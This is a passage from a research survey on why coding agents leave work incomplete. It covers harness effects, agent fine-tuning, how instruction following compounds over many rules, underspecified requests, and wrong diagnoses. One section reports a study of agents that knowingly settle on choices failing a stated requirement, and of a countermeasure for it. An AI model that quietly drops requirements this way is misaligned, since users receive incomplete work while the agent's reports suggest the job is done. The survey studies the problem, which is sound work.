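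The harnesses' rules explain part of this contrast. OpenCode, the third harness, had no turn limit, so no run there could fail by running out of turns. The 42% from SWE-Compass is for Qwen3-Coder in SWE-Agent, and the model might fail differently in another harness. The harness alone can't explain the gap with Claude, since both models used the same one, but it may have suited one better than the other.

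More careful recent studies suggest that large harness effects are the exception. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 45 difficult tasks, switching harness typically changed the result for 13% of them, the same share as rerunning the agent with nothing changed. No harness was consistently best. But OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the others with Qwen3.8-27B on a larger set of tasks, and 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the difficult ones.

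The Qwen result shows how a harness can make a model's work look unfinished. When a response reached the maximum length, OpenCode didn't ask the model to continue, so the harness received only part of the response. The loss coincided with these cut-off responses.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of related programming requests and found that no alternative harness improved on mini-SWE-agent for any of the models. Between 67% and 90% of the chains had the same result in another harness. But a harness can still matter when the model's context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) changed a harness to shorten old tool results and respond when the agent stalled. The same model then produced more complete solutions with a small context window, while with a large one the results were close on two of the three benchmarks.

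Models with narrow agent training may still show larger effects. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues (2026) in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another, while base models varied far less. The Qwen Team also saw limited transfer when training Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is consistent with that result.

A mismatch between a model and its tool can reduce a capable model's score to zero. In Los Techies' *Single-Shot Lies*, a developer reports that qwen3-coder:30b scored 0 out of 100 in the coding tool aider, which rejected its edits as malformed. The general-purpose gemma4 also failed, because it explained the code instead of editing files. Los Techies' follow-up, *The Config That Changed Everything* (2026), reports that qwen3-coder's score on a smaller task rose from 0 to 100 when it was allowed to return whole files instead of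 just the changes. But the developer later blamed the failure on the original task on the model's trouble with setting up a project, because its score rose to 90 once the project files were in place. With so few tasks and runs, these results only illustrate that a score of zero can have more than one explanation.

### Training a code model to work as an agent

If a code model fails because it can't operate the harness, training it to do so should help even if it learns nothing new about code. *SEAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct. In OpenHands, the model solved only 3.7% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, and half of its runs ended without editing the project's code. The researchers attributed this to poor instruction following, incorrect tool use and endless repetition.

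They collected 3,168 runs by stronger models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 186 other tasks. For each task, they merged the runs into a tree, in which runs shared a branch until their steps differed. They scored each step by the share of runs through it that eventually succeeded. For example, after reading a file, 8 out of 10 agents that ran a test might succeed, but only 1 out of 10 that searched the whole project. Running the test would then score 0.8, and searching the project 0.1. When the scores of two alternative steps differed by more than 0.5, the researchers paired them as a better and a worse action, which gave them 983 pairs.

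Training had two stages. The model first learned to imitate the successful runs. It then learned from the pairs through direct preference optimisation, which minimises this loss:

−ln σ(β [ln(P(a⁺) / P₀(a⁺)) − ln(P(a⁻) / P₀(a⁻))])

Here a⁺ is the better action and a⁻ the worse one. P is the probability the current model assigns to an action, and P₀ is the probability a fixed reference copy assigns to it. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. If the model starts out identical to the reference copy, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the worse action to the better one.

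| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, solved | 3.7% | 17.7% |
| SWE-bench Lite, no edit made | 50.3% | 17.0% |
| SWE-bench Lite, stuck in a loop | 35.0% | 22.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, solved | 2.8% | 21.8% |
| HumanEvalFix without a harness, solved | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| HumanEvalFix in OpenHands, solved | 31.1% | 62.8% |
| HumanEvalFix in OpenHands, empty or incomplete patch | 43.3% | 10.4% |

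HumanEvalFix is a benchmark of 164 short functions for a model to repair. Without a harness, the model did slightly worse after training than before, so it had not become better at fixing code in one reply. In the OpenHands harness, its success rate doubled.

The figures also suggest that nearly all of the loss with the harness on these short problems came from failing to deliver a complete patch. If we exclude empty and incomplete patches, the original model solved about 55% of the remaining problems, almost exactly its rate without a harness. The same calculation for the 7-billion-parameter version gives 48%, compared with 47% without a harness.

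On the real projects in SWE-bench Lite, the training reduced empty results and also raised the success rate among runs in which the model changed some code, from about 7% to 21%. Across all runs, imitation alone raised the success rate to 13.0%, and preference training alone raised it to 10.7%. Most of the gain therefore did not require the preference pairs, although combining the two stages worked best.

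The researchers also had the original and trained models build five small applications, which five developers rated from 1 to 5. The average rating for working features was 1.8 for the original model and 3.1 for the trained one. The original model's to-do list had an "Add" button that didn't add items, while the trained model's list worked.

Much of the improvement didn't carry over to a different harness. In AutoCodeRover, which takes the model through fixed stages, the trained model solved 5.7% of SWE-bench Lite, up from 2.0% before training. GPT-4o solved 30.7% in the same harness, although it was only slightly ahead of the trained model in OpenHands.

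Zhang and colleagues didn't give the general-purpose Qwen2.5-14B the same training or report how it performed in OpenHands without it. It might have left just as many runs without an edit. They also measured empty patches and loops but not instruction following, so their results can't distinguish a model that ignores the harness's rules from one that understands them but can't use the tools.

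## Measuring instruction following against task success

A coding agent that ignores its instructions should leave more tasks unfinished. If so, testing how well models follow rules should identify the unreliable ones before anyone gives them a whole project. AgentBench offered some evidence for this link in 2023, but that evidence depended on two games. Several groups have since scored instruction following rule by rule, and some also scored whether the task succeeded.

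### The claim and the data that would test it

The claim is that, across models, better instruction following predicts more reliable completion of agentic tasks, over and above coding skill. As an equation, with one set of values for each model:

S = a + bC + gG + cI + error

S is the share of whole tasks that the model completes, C is its coding skill, G is its general ability, and I is the share of rules it follows. Researchers would estimate a, b, g and c from the data, and the claim is that c is greater than zero. Without C and G, the equation would provide little evidence for this claim, because larger and newer models tend to do better at everything, so I and S would rise together even if following rules didn't help models complete tasks.

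The test requires measuring I and S for the same models in the same harness, but on separate tasks. On shared tasks, one forgotten requirement could lower both scores, and the link would hold by definition. In a sense it always does, since semantic completeness means carrying out every instruction, but the broader claim is that how well a model follows some rules predicts whether it will finish an unrelated job. The tasks must also be hard enough for success rates to differ.

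Adding a term for specialisation to the equation would help test whether instruction following (I) explains a difference between code-specialised and general-purpose models. If it does, the specialisation term should shrink towards zero when I is included.

### How small lapses add up

The claim is plausible because a whole task usually has many requirements. If a model meets each of n requirements with probability p, and each independently of the others, it meets all of them with probability pⁿ:

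| Requirements (n) | All met, p = 0.95 | All met, p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% |

Two models that differ by 5 points on a single requirement differ by 25 points on a task with ten.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a model that forgets to filter out negative numbers in `top_scores` may well forget to check n too. A model with p = 0.95 could finish anywhere from 50% to 95% of ten-requirement tasks, depending on how its lapses cluster. It would finish 95% if it missed all ten requirements whenever it missed one, and 50% if it never missed two on the same task, since the ten 5% chances of a lapse would then add up.

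### What happens when a prompt contains more rules

In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the decline directly by giving 31 models more than 2,000 short Python tasks, each with up to five rules from a list of 30. The rules concern how the code looks and include a maximum line length, a limit on branches in each function and a particular documentation style. Software checks whether the code follows each rule, and ordinary tests separately check whether the program works.

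These are results for 1,140 practical programming tasks, with all the rules in one prompt. The last column raises the average rate in the column before it to the fifth power:

| Model | Followed, one rule | All five followed | Average for each of five | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 88.8% | 46.8% | 85.6% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 | 82.9% | 34.4% | 81.8% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 30.7% | 79.5% | 31.7% |
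| Qwen2.5-72B (general) | 73.7% | 16.8% | 70.3% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 71.4% | 12.8% | 65.8% | 12.3% |

The simple formula works very well here, but only with the rates from the five-rule prompts, because models followed each rule slightly less often when the prompt contained others. Claude's 88.8% rate on single-rule prompts would have predicted that it follows all five rules 55% of the time.

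The close match doesn't prove that the lapses were independent, because two effects may cancel out. First, some rules were much harder than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 52% of the documentation rules and 99% of the error-handling rules. For the same average rate, uneven difficulty lowers the chance of following every rule. For example, rates of 100% and 60% multiply to 60%, while two rates of 80% give 64%. Second, that chance rises when lapses cluster in the same programs. Clustering seems to have been the stronger effect on contest problems, where Claude 4 Opus followed all five rules 35.2% of the time, compared with the 30.3% given by the formula.

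Following more rules didn't make the programs work better. With five rules in the prompt, the average pass rate fell by 5.8% of its original value. When models instead received the rules one at a time and revised their programs after each, they followed all five somewhat more often, but the pass rate fell by 9.3%. Repeated revision may explain the larger drop, since each revision can introduce new errors.

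The published scores give a correlation of about 0.6 between the 31 models' pass rates without rules and the share of five rules they followed, so models that solve more tasks tend to follow more rules, but the link is loose. The Qwen2.5 models in the table are an exception. Without rules, the coder solved 49.4% of the tasks and the general model 44.4%, but the general model followed more rules. This fits the claim about code-specialised models, although the general model has more than twice as many parameters, and writing one short program is not an agentic task.

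Zhong and colleagues also compared their scores with votes in which people chose the better of two models' answers to coding questions. A combination of pass rate and instruction following matched the votes better than either score alone. That is a good reason to measure both, but a vote for an answer doesn't mean the answer was complete.

### Rules that fail every time

Many software projects now contain a file of standing instructions for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. For *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected 621 versions of such files and 6,541 commits that agents made under them. A code model wrote a script to check each suitable instruction, and the researchers could apply 2,053 of these scripts to at least one relevant commit.

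Instructions had an average compliance rate of 59.8%, but few were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of instructions in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. Part of this split is inevitable, because the typical instruction had only three relevant commits and a quarter had just one. But even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86% were followed either every time or never.

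Such a split changes the meaning of pⁿ. An average of 95% could mean that a model breaks each rule 5% of the time, or that it always breaks the same 5% of rules. With ten rules drawn at random, about 60% of attempts would follow all of them either way. But retrying a failed attempt will often succeed in the first case and never in the second.

The scripts may exaggerate the split. One of the researchers inspected 94 of them and found that only 67 correctly checked what the instruction said. The most common mistake was to require a word-for-word match with an example from the file, which could make it look as though agents never followed a rule. Many other scripts reported compliance whenever they found nothing to check. The study compares agents (Copilot, Claude Code and Codex), each of which may run several models. It doesn't measure whether the work succeeded.

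McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, avoided unreliable scripts by using one trivial rule, that every new or changed function must begin with the comment `// @tracked`. The experiment covered 1,650 sessions in Claude Code, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. McMillan detected no effect from varying the length of the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule, the number of files, or whether a second file contradicted the rule.

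Compliance did fall as a session went on. With each further function, the odds that the agent would add the comment fell by about 5.6% on average. An agent that started at 70% would be at 68.8% one function later and about 57% ten functions later. The decline was uneven: it was steep when the agent built an analytics page and absent overall when it added a login system. The first omission typically came as early as the fourth function. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and hadn't planned to test for it, so the finding needs to be replicated.

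In the same data, lapses accumulated when one rule applied many times. On the three longer tasks, which averaged 15 to 18 functions, agents added the comment to between 45% and 73% of functions. The published counts imply that at least 674 of those 690 sessions had an omission.

McMillan also compared compliance with the share of each task's tests that the code passed. The correlation was 0.10, and McMillan detected no link after allowing for differences between tasks. This is weak evidence against the claim, since a comment has no effect on whether code works, and the study mostly compared runs of a single model.

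### High goal scores with mediocre instruction following

A fairer test would use instructions that matter to the job and a wide range of models. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, June 2026) comes closer to this, with results for 19 combinations of model and harness on about 1,000 tasks. AI agents generated the tasks from about 500 skills, which are packages of reusable instructions for a particular kind of work. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and their colleagues all work for Tessl, a company with a public registry of such skills.

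Each model attempted the tasks with and without the relevant skill. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then gave each attempt up to 100 points for reaching the goal and up to 100 for following the skill's instructions. In one task, the agent had to repair a script that used an outdated command-line tool. An attempt could earn goal points if the repaired script downloaded the right model to the right folder, and instruction points if it used the exact new commands.

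| Model | Instructions, without skill | Instructions, with skill | Goal, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.8 | 88.0 | 97.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 51.2 | 85.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5 | 79.9 | 96.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.7 | 60.1 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.3 | 57.3 | 84.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 30.4 | 46.8 | 66.0 |

With a skill, 14 of the 19 combinations scored above 90 for the goal. A model can miss many instructions and still finish the job. Kimi K2.6, for example, missed about 40% of the instruction points but scored 92.0. It is a general-purpose model, so weak instruction following isn't limited to code-specialised ones. Qwen3-Coder-Next followed instructions almost as well as Kimi but scored nearly 8 points lower for the goal, so something else must explain the gap. One possible cause is the harness, since Kimi ran in Claude Code and Qwen3-Coder-Next in OpenHands.

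A weaker version of the claim has more support. Across all 19 combinations, the two scores with a skill have a correlation of about 0.92, which barely changes without the two Nemotron models, which did badly on both. The claim predicts such a correlation, but so does the possibility that better models do better at everything. The study didn't measure coding ability separately, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. A single judge also gave both scores, so a favourable view of a run could have raised both.

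The high goal scores limit what can be inferred in either direction. A model at 97 has almost no room to improve, so better instruction following could hardly raise its goal score. Small gaps near the ceiling can also be large in relative terms. Kimi lost 8.0 goal points, more than three times the 2.5 that Claude Opus 4.8 lost, and on harder tasks that difference might become a wide gap in success. Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their generated tasks were not difficult enough to separate strong models.

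A model can average 92 by finishing most of its tasks perfectly and failing a few badly, or by leaving a small piece out of nearly all of them. The second pattern is much worse for someone who needs complete work, so the average should not be read as the percentage of tasks the model finished.

### Following a rule or doing it anyway

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.8 for following a skill's instructions without having seen them, almost the same as the 60.1 that Kimi K2.6 scored after reading them. A good model would evidently do much of what a skill specifies unprompted, so a raw score doesn't separate instruction following from what the model would have done anyway. Of the two weak models, Kimi had the higher raw score, but reading the skill helped Qwen3-Coder-Next more, adding 21.0 points compared with 11.4 for Kimi.

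In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to separate following a rule from behaving that way by default. The team, mostly from ByteDance, ran coding tasks with a rule left out and observed what nine models did. Where this gave no clear evidence, they relied on existing labels. They could then calculate a second score from only the rules that go against a model's usual behaviour.

Twelve general-purpose models attempted each of 60 tasks three times, under rules that came from users, project files, system prompts and tool descriptions. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of all applicable rules, but between 66.1% and 78.6% of those that opposed their defaults. Every model scored lower on the rules that opposed its defaults than on all rules combined, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. About half of the verdicts concerned rules that opposed defaults, so the average gap between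 those rules and the rest was about 12 points.

These figures are quite uncertain. A language model helped decide 86.8% of the verdicts, and in an earlier check it agreed with human judges only 69% of the time. A different model as judge agreed on just 62%. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size, because the gap also appeared for all 12 models in the verdicts that software alone decided, where it was larger, at 13 points.

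Huang and colleagues also give one of the few direct counts of omissions. Of 8,440 broken rules, 77% required an action that the agent didn't take or a minimum that it didn't reach, and 21% prohibited or limited something. Omissions were more common mainly because most of the rules were of the first kind, since agents broke the two kinds at similar rates (23.8% and 20.8%).

In this study, Kimi K2.6 scored about 10 points below Claude Opus 4.7, whereas the gap between them on the skills tasks was almost 28 points. A model's instruction following therefore depends heavily on the rules and the harness, which makes it harder to predict success elsewhere from a single score. The study doesn't report whether the agents completed their tasks, and it included no code-specialised model.

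### Code and general models on instructed completion

*SWE-IF* had only one code-specialised model, but *C3-Bench* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese institutions, compares over 40 models of both kinds. Each task removes a piece of Python code and asks the model to fill the gap in a specified way. Some instructions prescribe a method, such as a particular algorithm or kind of loop. Others prescribe only the amount of code, such as a certain number of lines. The average scores for following instructions include:

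| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 (general) | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (general) | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (general) | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 22.8% |
| CodeLlama-70B-Instruct | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (general) | 9.6% |

The paper emphasises the gap between the best proprietary models and the open code models, which was much smaller on conventional completion benchmarks. But the proprietary models are general-purpose and differ from the open ones in training and probably in size. Within the Qwen family, the code-specialised model followed more than twice as many instructions as the general one.

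The same two Qwen models ranked in the opposite order when Zhong and colleagues asked for whole programs with rules about style. The coder model's training included filling gaps in code, which may explain its advantage here. Whether a code-specialised model follows instructions better than its general-purpose counterpart can therefore depend on the kind of request.

Fine-tuning can also reduce the weakness. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 200,000 examples of instructed completion, and the resulting model followed 66.6% of the instructions, more than any other model they tested. However, much of the gain came from instructions about the amount of code, where the score reached 80.7%, and the training examples closely resembled the test.

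*C3-Bench* is flawed as evidence for the main claim because it credits a model with following a prescribed method only if the code also passes its tests, so the instruction score isn't separate from task success. *C3-Bench* also tested five models with the instructions removed. Their code used the prescribed method much less often but passed the tests about as often. These instructions determine how the model fills in the missing code but have little effect on whether the program works.

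### The missing comparison

At least four general-purpose models have scores both from Zhong and colleagues and from SWE-Compass, the test of agents on real software projects. Putting these together gives a rough idea of what a proper test might find, though the two studies may have used different versions of some models:

| Model | Short programs solved | Rules followed, five in prompt | Agentic tasks, average score |
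|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.8% | 81.3% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.4% | 79.5% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 48.9% | 78.6% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.2% | 65.1% | 16.5% |

The four models rank in the same order on rules and on agentic tasks, although their results on short programs are within 3 points of one another. The claim predicts this matching order, but four models would match by chance one time in 24. The sizes of the gaps fit the claim less well. Claude and Qwen3-235B are less than 3 points apart on rules but 13 points apart on agentic tasks, while Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 are far apart on rules but close on agentic tasks.

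Clearly, models miss explicit rules, the misses compound as rules are added, and a program can work without following the instructions about how to write it. It is still unknown whether instruction following predicts the completion of long tasks among models with equal coding skill and general ability, because none of these studies measured all four on the same models.

Qwen3-Coder-Next and Qwen3-Next would be a good first pair to compare because they share a base model and a size. Researchers could run both in several harnesses, on projects hard enough that neither usually succeeds, and check every requirement, including those without tests. They would measure instruction following on other tasks, with rules that go against each model's default behavior. One pair can't establish a trend across models, but it could show whether the model that follows rules better also leaves less of the work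 undone.

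## Experiments that change the instructions

If `top_scores` returns a negative score, the request may never have mentioned negative scores, or the model may have ignored the sentence that did. A test fails the same way in both cases, but researchers can tell them apart by changing only the instructions and keeping the model and task fixed. The request was at fault if the model filters out negative scores once the instructions say to, and the model was at fault if it still doesn't.

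To find out whether code-specialised models are worse, researchers need to test a code model and a general one on both vague and full versions of the instructions. For example, the general model might complete 50 of 100 tasks and the code model 40 when the requests are vague, while both complete 70 when the requests are full. The code model would then be worse at guessing what people leave unsaid, but just as good at following what they say. If the general model still led by 10 tasks with full requests, missing details wouldn't explain the gap.

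### Spelling out the constraints

In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026), 72 people with some training in software requirements used ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose model, to write a short Python program. Half the participants wrote a function to find free meeting times in a day's calendar. The others wrote one to check whether limited resources could satisfy a set of requests. The task descriptions deliberately left gaps. For instance, the calendar task mentioned typical working hours but didn't say what they were.

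The researchers divided the participants at random into three groups of 24, balanced for experience. One group went straight to ChatGPT. Another first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The last group filled in a long template, which also asked for invariants (properties that every valid result must have), forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for breaking ties. Each program then faced 33 hidden tests, which the researchers had sorted into five kinds:

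| | No specification | Short template | Long template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests failed, of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Kinds of failure per program, of 5 | 4.04 | 4.00 | 3.21 |
| **Share of tests failed, by kind** | | | |
| Omitted constraint | 76% | 71% | 51% |
| Broken invariant | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Unsupported assumption | 58% | 50% | 24% |
| Edge case | 48% | 48% | 31% |
| Tie-breaking | 8% | 0% | 0% |

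The long template cut the average number of failures by 47%, and the short one by only 9%. With the long template, programs also failed in 20.5% fewer ways, although a program that fails fewer tests will usually fail fewer kinds of test too.

The failure profile also changed. Without a specification, programs did worst on invariants, but with the long template they did worst on constraints. The model was the same throughout, so a failure profile depends partly on the request.

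Programs still failed half of the constraint tests with the long template, but not all of these failures came from the model. Participants had to guess some of the rules behind the hidden tests, so someone whose specification gave different working hours from the researchers' would fail however well ChatGPT followed it. Participants in this group also mentioned only 60% of the items in their own specifications when they prompted ChatGPT, so some rules never reached the model.

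The differences among the groups are very unlikely to be due to chance. A further analysis, adjusted for the task, estimated the reduction at 52% (margin of error 7% to 76%), but this result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Onagh and Nayebi also point out that filling in a template makes people plan and reflect, so the experiment changed more than the wording of the instructions.

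Functional requirements ranked highest in an analysis of which parts of a specification matter most. When a specification included them, the odds of passing a test were 2.80 times as high. But only the long template had a line for functional requirements, and the odds for the whole long-template group were also 2.80 times those for the short-template group. The figure probably reflects which template participants received, not the effect of that one line.

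Specifications also changed how participants judged the code. Those without one overestimated the share of tests their program would pass by about 23 percentage points, while those with the long template underestimated it by 22.

### Taking details away

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, did the reverse and introduced flaws into clear descriptions. They had GPT-4 rewrite the problems in HumanEval and MBPP by leaving out a detail, making the wording ambiguous, or adding a contradiction. Five researchers checked the rewrites. The models then wrote code from each version, which was scored with the original tests.

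The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these scores are now history. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by four of the seven:

| Model | HumanEval: original | Incomplete | Contradictory | MBPP: original | Incomplete | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 37.8 | 25.0 | 4.3 | 31.9 | 19.6 | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 75.6 | 53.0 | 8.5 | 43.8 | 27.8 | 26.7 |
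| Qwen2.5-7B (general) | 79.3 | 56.1 | 4.3 | 46.8 | 29.4 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4 (general) | 73.8 | 45.1 | 6.7 | 38.6 | 10.4 | 8.4 |

When details were missing from the task descriptions, the two code models lost about the same share of their original scores as Qwen2.5-7B, and a smaller share than GPT-4. On HumanEval, CodeLlama kept 66% of its original score and DeepSeek-Coder kept 70%, compared with 71% for Qwen and 61% for GPT-4. On MBPP, the code models and Qwen all kept between 61% and 63%, and GPT-4 kept only 27%. CodeLlama lost fewer points than Qwen on HumanEval (12.8 compared with 23.2), but it started from a much lower score.

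The code models lost less of their score on contradictory MBPP problems than the general-purpose models. DeepSeek-Coder kept 61% of its original score and CodeLlama 43%, while Qwen kept 30% and GPT-4 22%. The larger versions of the open models showed the same pattern. But the tests still checked the original task, so a model often had to disregard the conflicting sentence to pass. The code models may have been better at inferring what the user wanted, or they may have followed the instructions less closely. They may also have memorised the answers, since MBPP is public and Larbi and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have been trained on it.

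The missing details often led to code that ran but did the wrong thing. On HumanEval, the share of such programs rose from 20% to 39% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 17% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B when the descriptions were incomplete. One MBPP problem was to calculate the volume of a triangular prism. Without the word "triangular", a model wrote a function that took the area of the base as an input. That is a reasonable way to calculate the volume of a prism, but the program failed because the type of prism was missing from the request.

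GPT-4 and the Qwen models were the best at telling clear descriptions from flawed ones, so the general-purpose models had an advantage. Even their judgements were unreliable, scoring at most 0.47 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Spotting flaws also didn't guarantee good code. GPT-4 was among the best at spotting them, but its performance dropped the most when descriptions were incomplete.

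Giving a model the same request several times won't necessarily reveal that the request is incomplete. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, sampled programs repeatedly from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3. One MBPP problem asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude's programs consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests required the largest integer. Models settled on a single wrong interpretation in about 10% of the original MBPP problems, and in more than 50% of deliberately flawed versions.

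### Asking for details and ignoring them

An agent can also ask the user what is missing, and *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this part of the test. The benchmark has 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs on Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client, and then must build the software without further help. In a separate run, the same model answers questions about what the client wanted.

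GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the questions, and its software passed every test on 67 of the 100 tasks. Each task had only about five questions, so misunderstandings could still have caused many of the 33 failures. Across nine models, those that understood the client better also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.89, but more capable models may simply do better at both. None of the nine was a separate code model.

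Agents sometimes fail to meet a request even when it is clear. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that consider a choice that would meet a stated requirement, then settle on one that doesn't, for a reason they find acceptable. Wang and Zhang instructed agents to report such choices and check each one against the task description. This raised the first-attempt success rate by an average of 5.09% on the DeepSWE benchmark and 7.06% on the harder part of SWE-bench Pro. The omissions came from the model, since the agents already had the requirement, but changing the instructions still reduced them.

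### General advice in a system prompt

Developers often put standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's request. In *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026) tested five system prompts of increasing length. The shortest told the model only that it was a skilled code generator and should write the method described. The others added rules one at a time: follow the given signature, handle invalid inputs, reason step by step, and cover enough edge cases to pass all potential tests.

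The researchers gave 230 Java and 230 Python problems to three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and to the general-purpose GPT-OSS-20B. The prompt contained no worked examples, the same three examples every time, or three examples chosen for their similarity to the problem. The table gives the percentage of Java problems solved with the shortest and longest system prompts, when the model always chose the most probable next token:

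| Model | No examples | Fixed examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 32.61 → 26.52 | 29.57 → 33.04 | 26.09 → 31.30 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.61 → 35.22 | 13.04 → 28.70 | 12.17 → 21.30 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37.39 → 39.57 | 6.96 → 27.83 | 17.83 → 34.35 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (general) | 39.57 → 40.00 | 14.35 → 29.57 | 26.09 → 39.57 |

Without examples, the longest prompt hurt the smallest code model and made no statistically significant difference to the others. But the prompt that added step-by-step reasoning raised the 32-billion-parameter code model's score to 42.61%. With examples, the longest prompt helped the three larger models a great deal. In Python, the choice of prompt hardly mattered for any model.

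Much of the improvement only reversed a drop that the examples had caused. Adding three fixed examples to the shortest prompt cut the largest code model's score from 37.39% to 6.96%, and no system prompt fully restored it. The researchers didn't sort these failures by kind, so the programs may have been incomplete or merely in the wrong form.

GPT-OSS-20B responded much as the two larger code models did, while the smallest code model behaved differently. Size seems to matter more here than specialisation. But GPT-OSS-20B comes from a different family than the Qwen models, so differences in architecture, training data and tokenisation could hide an effect of specialisation.

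One Java problem shows that a passing test can be misleading. The method had to read a stream of data of unknown length. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B passed with only one of the five prompts, and that code relied on the whole stream arriving in a single read. With the longest prompt, the model wrote code that kept reading until the stream ended. This code was more complete in that respect but failed, probably because it reset the wrong variable or didn't close the stream.

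The advice to cover edge cases did little on its own, perhaps because it doesn't specify any. Onagh and Nayebi's participants, who had to write out the particular cases, got much better programs.

### Following a wrong diagnosis

Detailed instructions can also be wrong. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, July 2026) tested five models on repairing 538 faulty Python programs. Each model tried every program once with a correct diagnosis of the bug, once with a confidently worded diagnosis that placed the bug in the wrong part of the code, and once with no diagnosis.

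In one program, the fault was a misspelled method name, but the wrong diagnosis blamed the code for turning right. The model rewrote that code and left the misspelling alone. These are the numbers of programs that each model repaired, worked out from the published counts:

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | Repaired only with the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex (code) | 518 | 459 | 68 |
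| Qwen3-Coder (code) | 397 | 313 | 118 |
| Kimi K2.5 (general) | 484 | 353 | 147 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (general) | 485 | 323 | 175 |
| GLM-5 (general) | 466 | 302 | 187 |

Every model did much worse with the wrong diagnosis than with the correct one. Jaiswal and colleagues write that a wrong diagnosis was also worse than none, although a caption in the paper limits this to the three open models: Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. The prompt without a diagnosis also told the model to check edge cases and input limits, so the difference between having a wrong diagnosis and having none may not be due to the diagnosis alone.

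When the researchers asked the models separately whether the wrong diagnoses had found the real cause, the models usually said no. The researchers' conclusion that models know an instruction is wrong and follow it anyway goes a little too far. The check included only wrong diagnoses, so a model that rejected every diagnosis would have got a perfect score. A direct question also prompts a model to look for a mistake, which a request for a repair doesn't. The models could usually recognise the error when asked, but they may not have noticed it while writing the code.

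The two code-specialised models lost the least, at 11 percentage points for GPT-5.3 Codex and 16 for Qwen3-Coder, compared with 24 to 30 for the general models. But Qwen3-Coder's advantage mostly disappears once we allow for its lower starting point. When given the wrong diagnosis, it failed on 30% of the programs it had repaired with the correct one, the same share as Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.3 Codex failed on only 13%, but it ran with a low level of reasoning while the other models ran with none.

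The researchers then continued with programs where the wrong diagnosis had increased the number of failed tests. In up to five more rounds, they gave the model a new wrong diagnosis and an example of a failed test. Most of the programs stayed broken, and most of those didn't recover when the models then had five rounds to repair them without outside advice. Qwen3-Coder had the most programs that never recovered and GPT-5.3 Codex the fewest, so the two code-specialised models were at opposite extremes.

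A model that edits the part of the program named in the mistaken diagnosis would pass a test of instruction following but fail a test of the program. Better instruction following can therefore make a model less reliable when the instruction is wrong, and any link between instruction following and reliability depends on how often users are right. The same problem affects the contradictory MBPP tasks, where the code models' higher scores could mean that they follow instructions less closely.

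Including a diagnosis in a repair request can help or hurt, depending on whether the diagnosis is correct. Suppose a model repairs 75% of programs when given a correct diagnosis, 55% when given a wrong one and 65% when given none. Including a diagnosis would then raise the overall repair rate only if the user was right more than half the time.

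## What compiler and test feedback repairs and what it leaves

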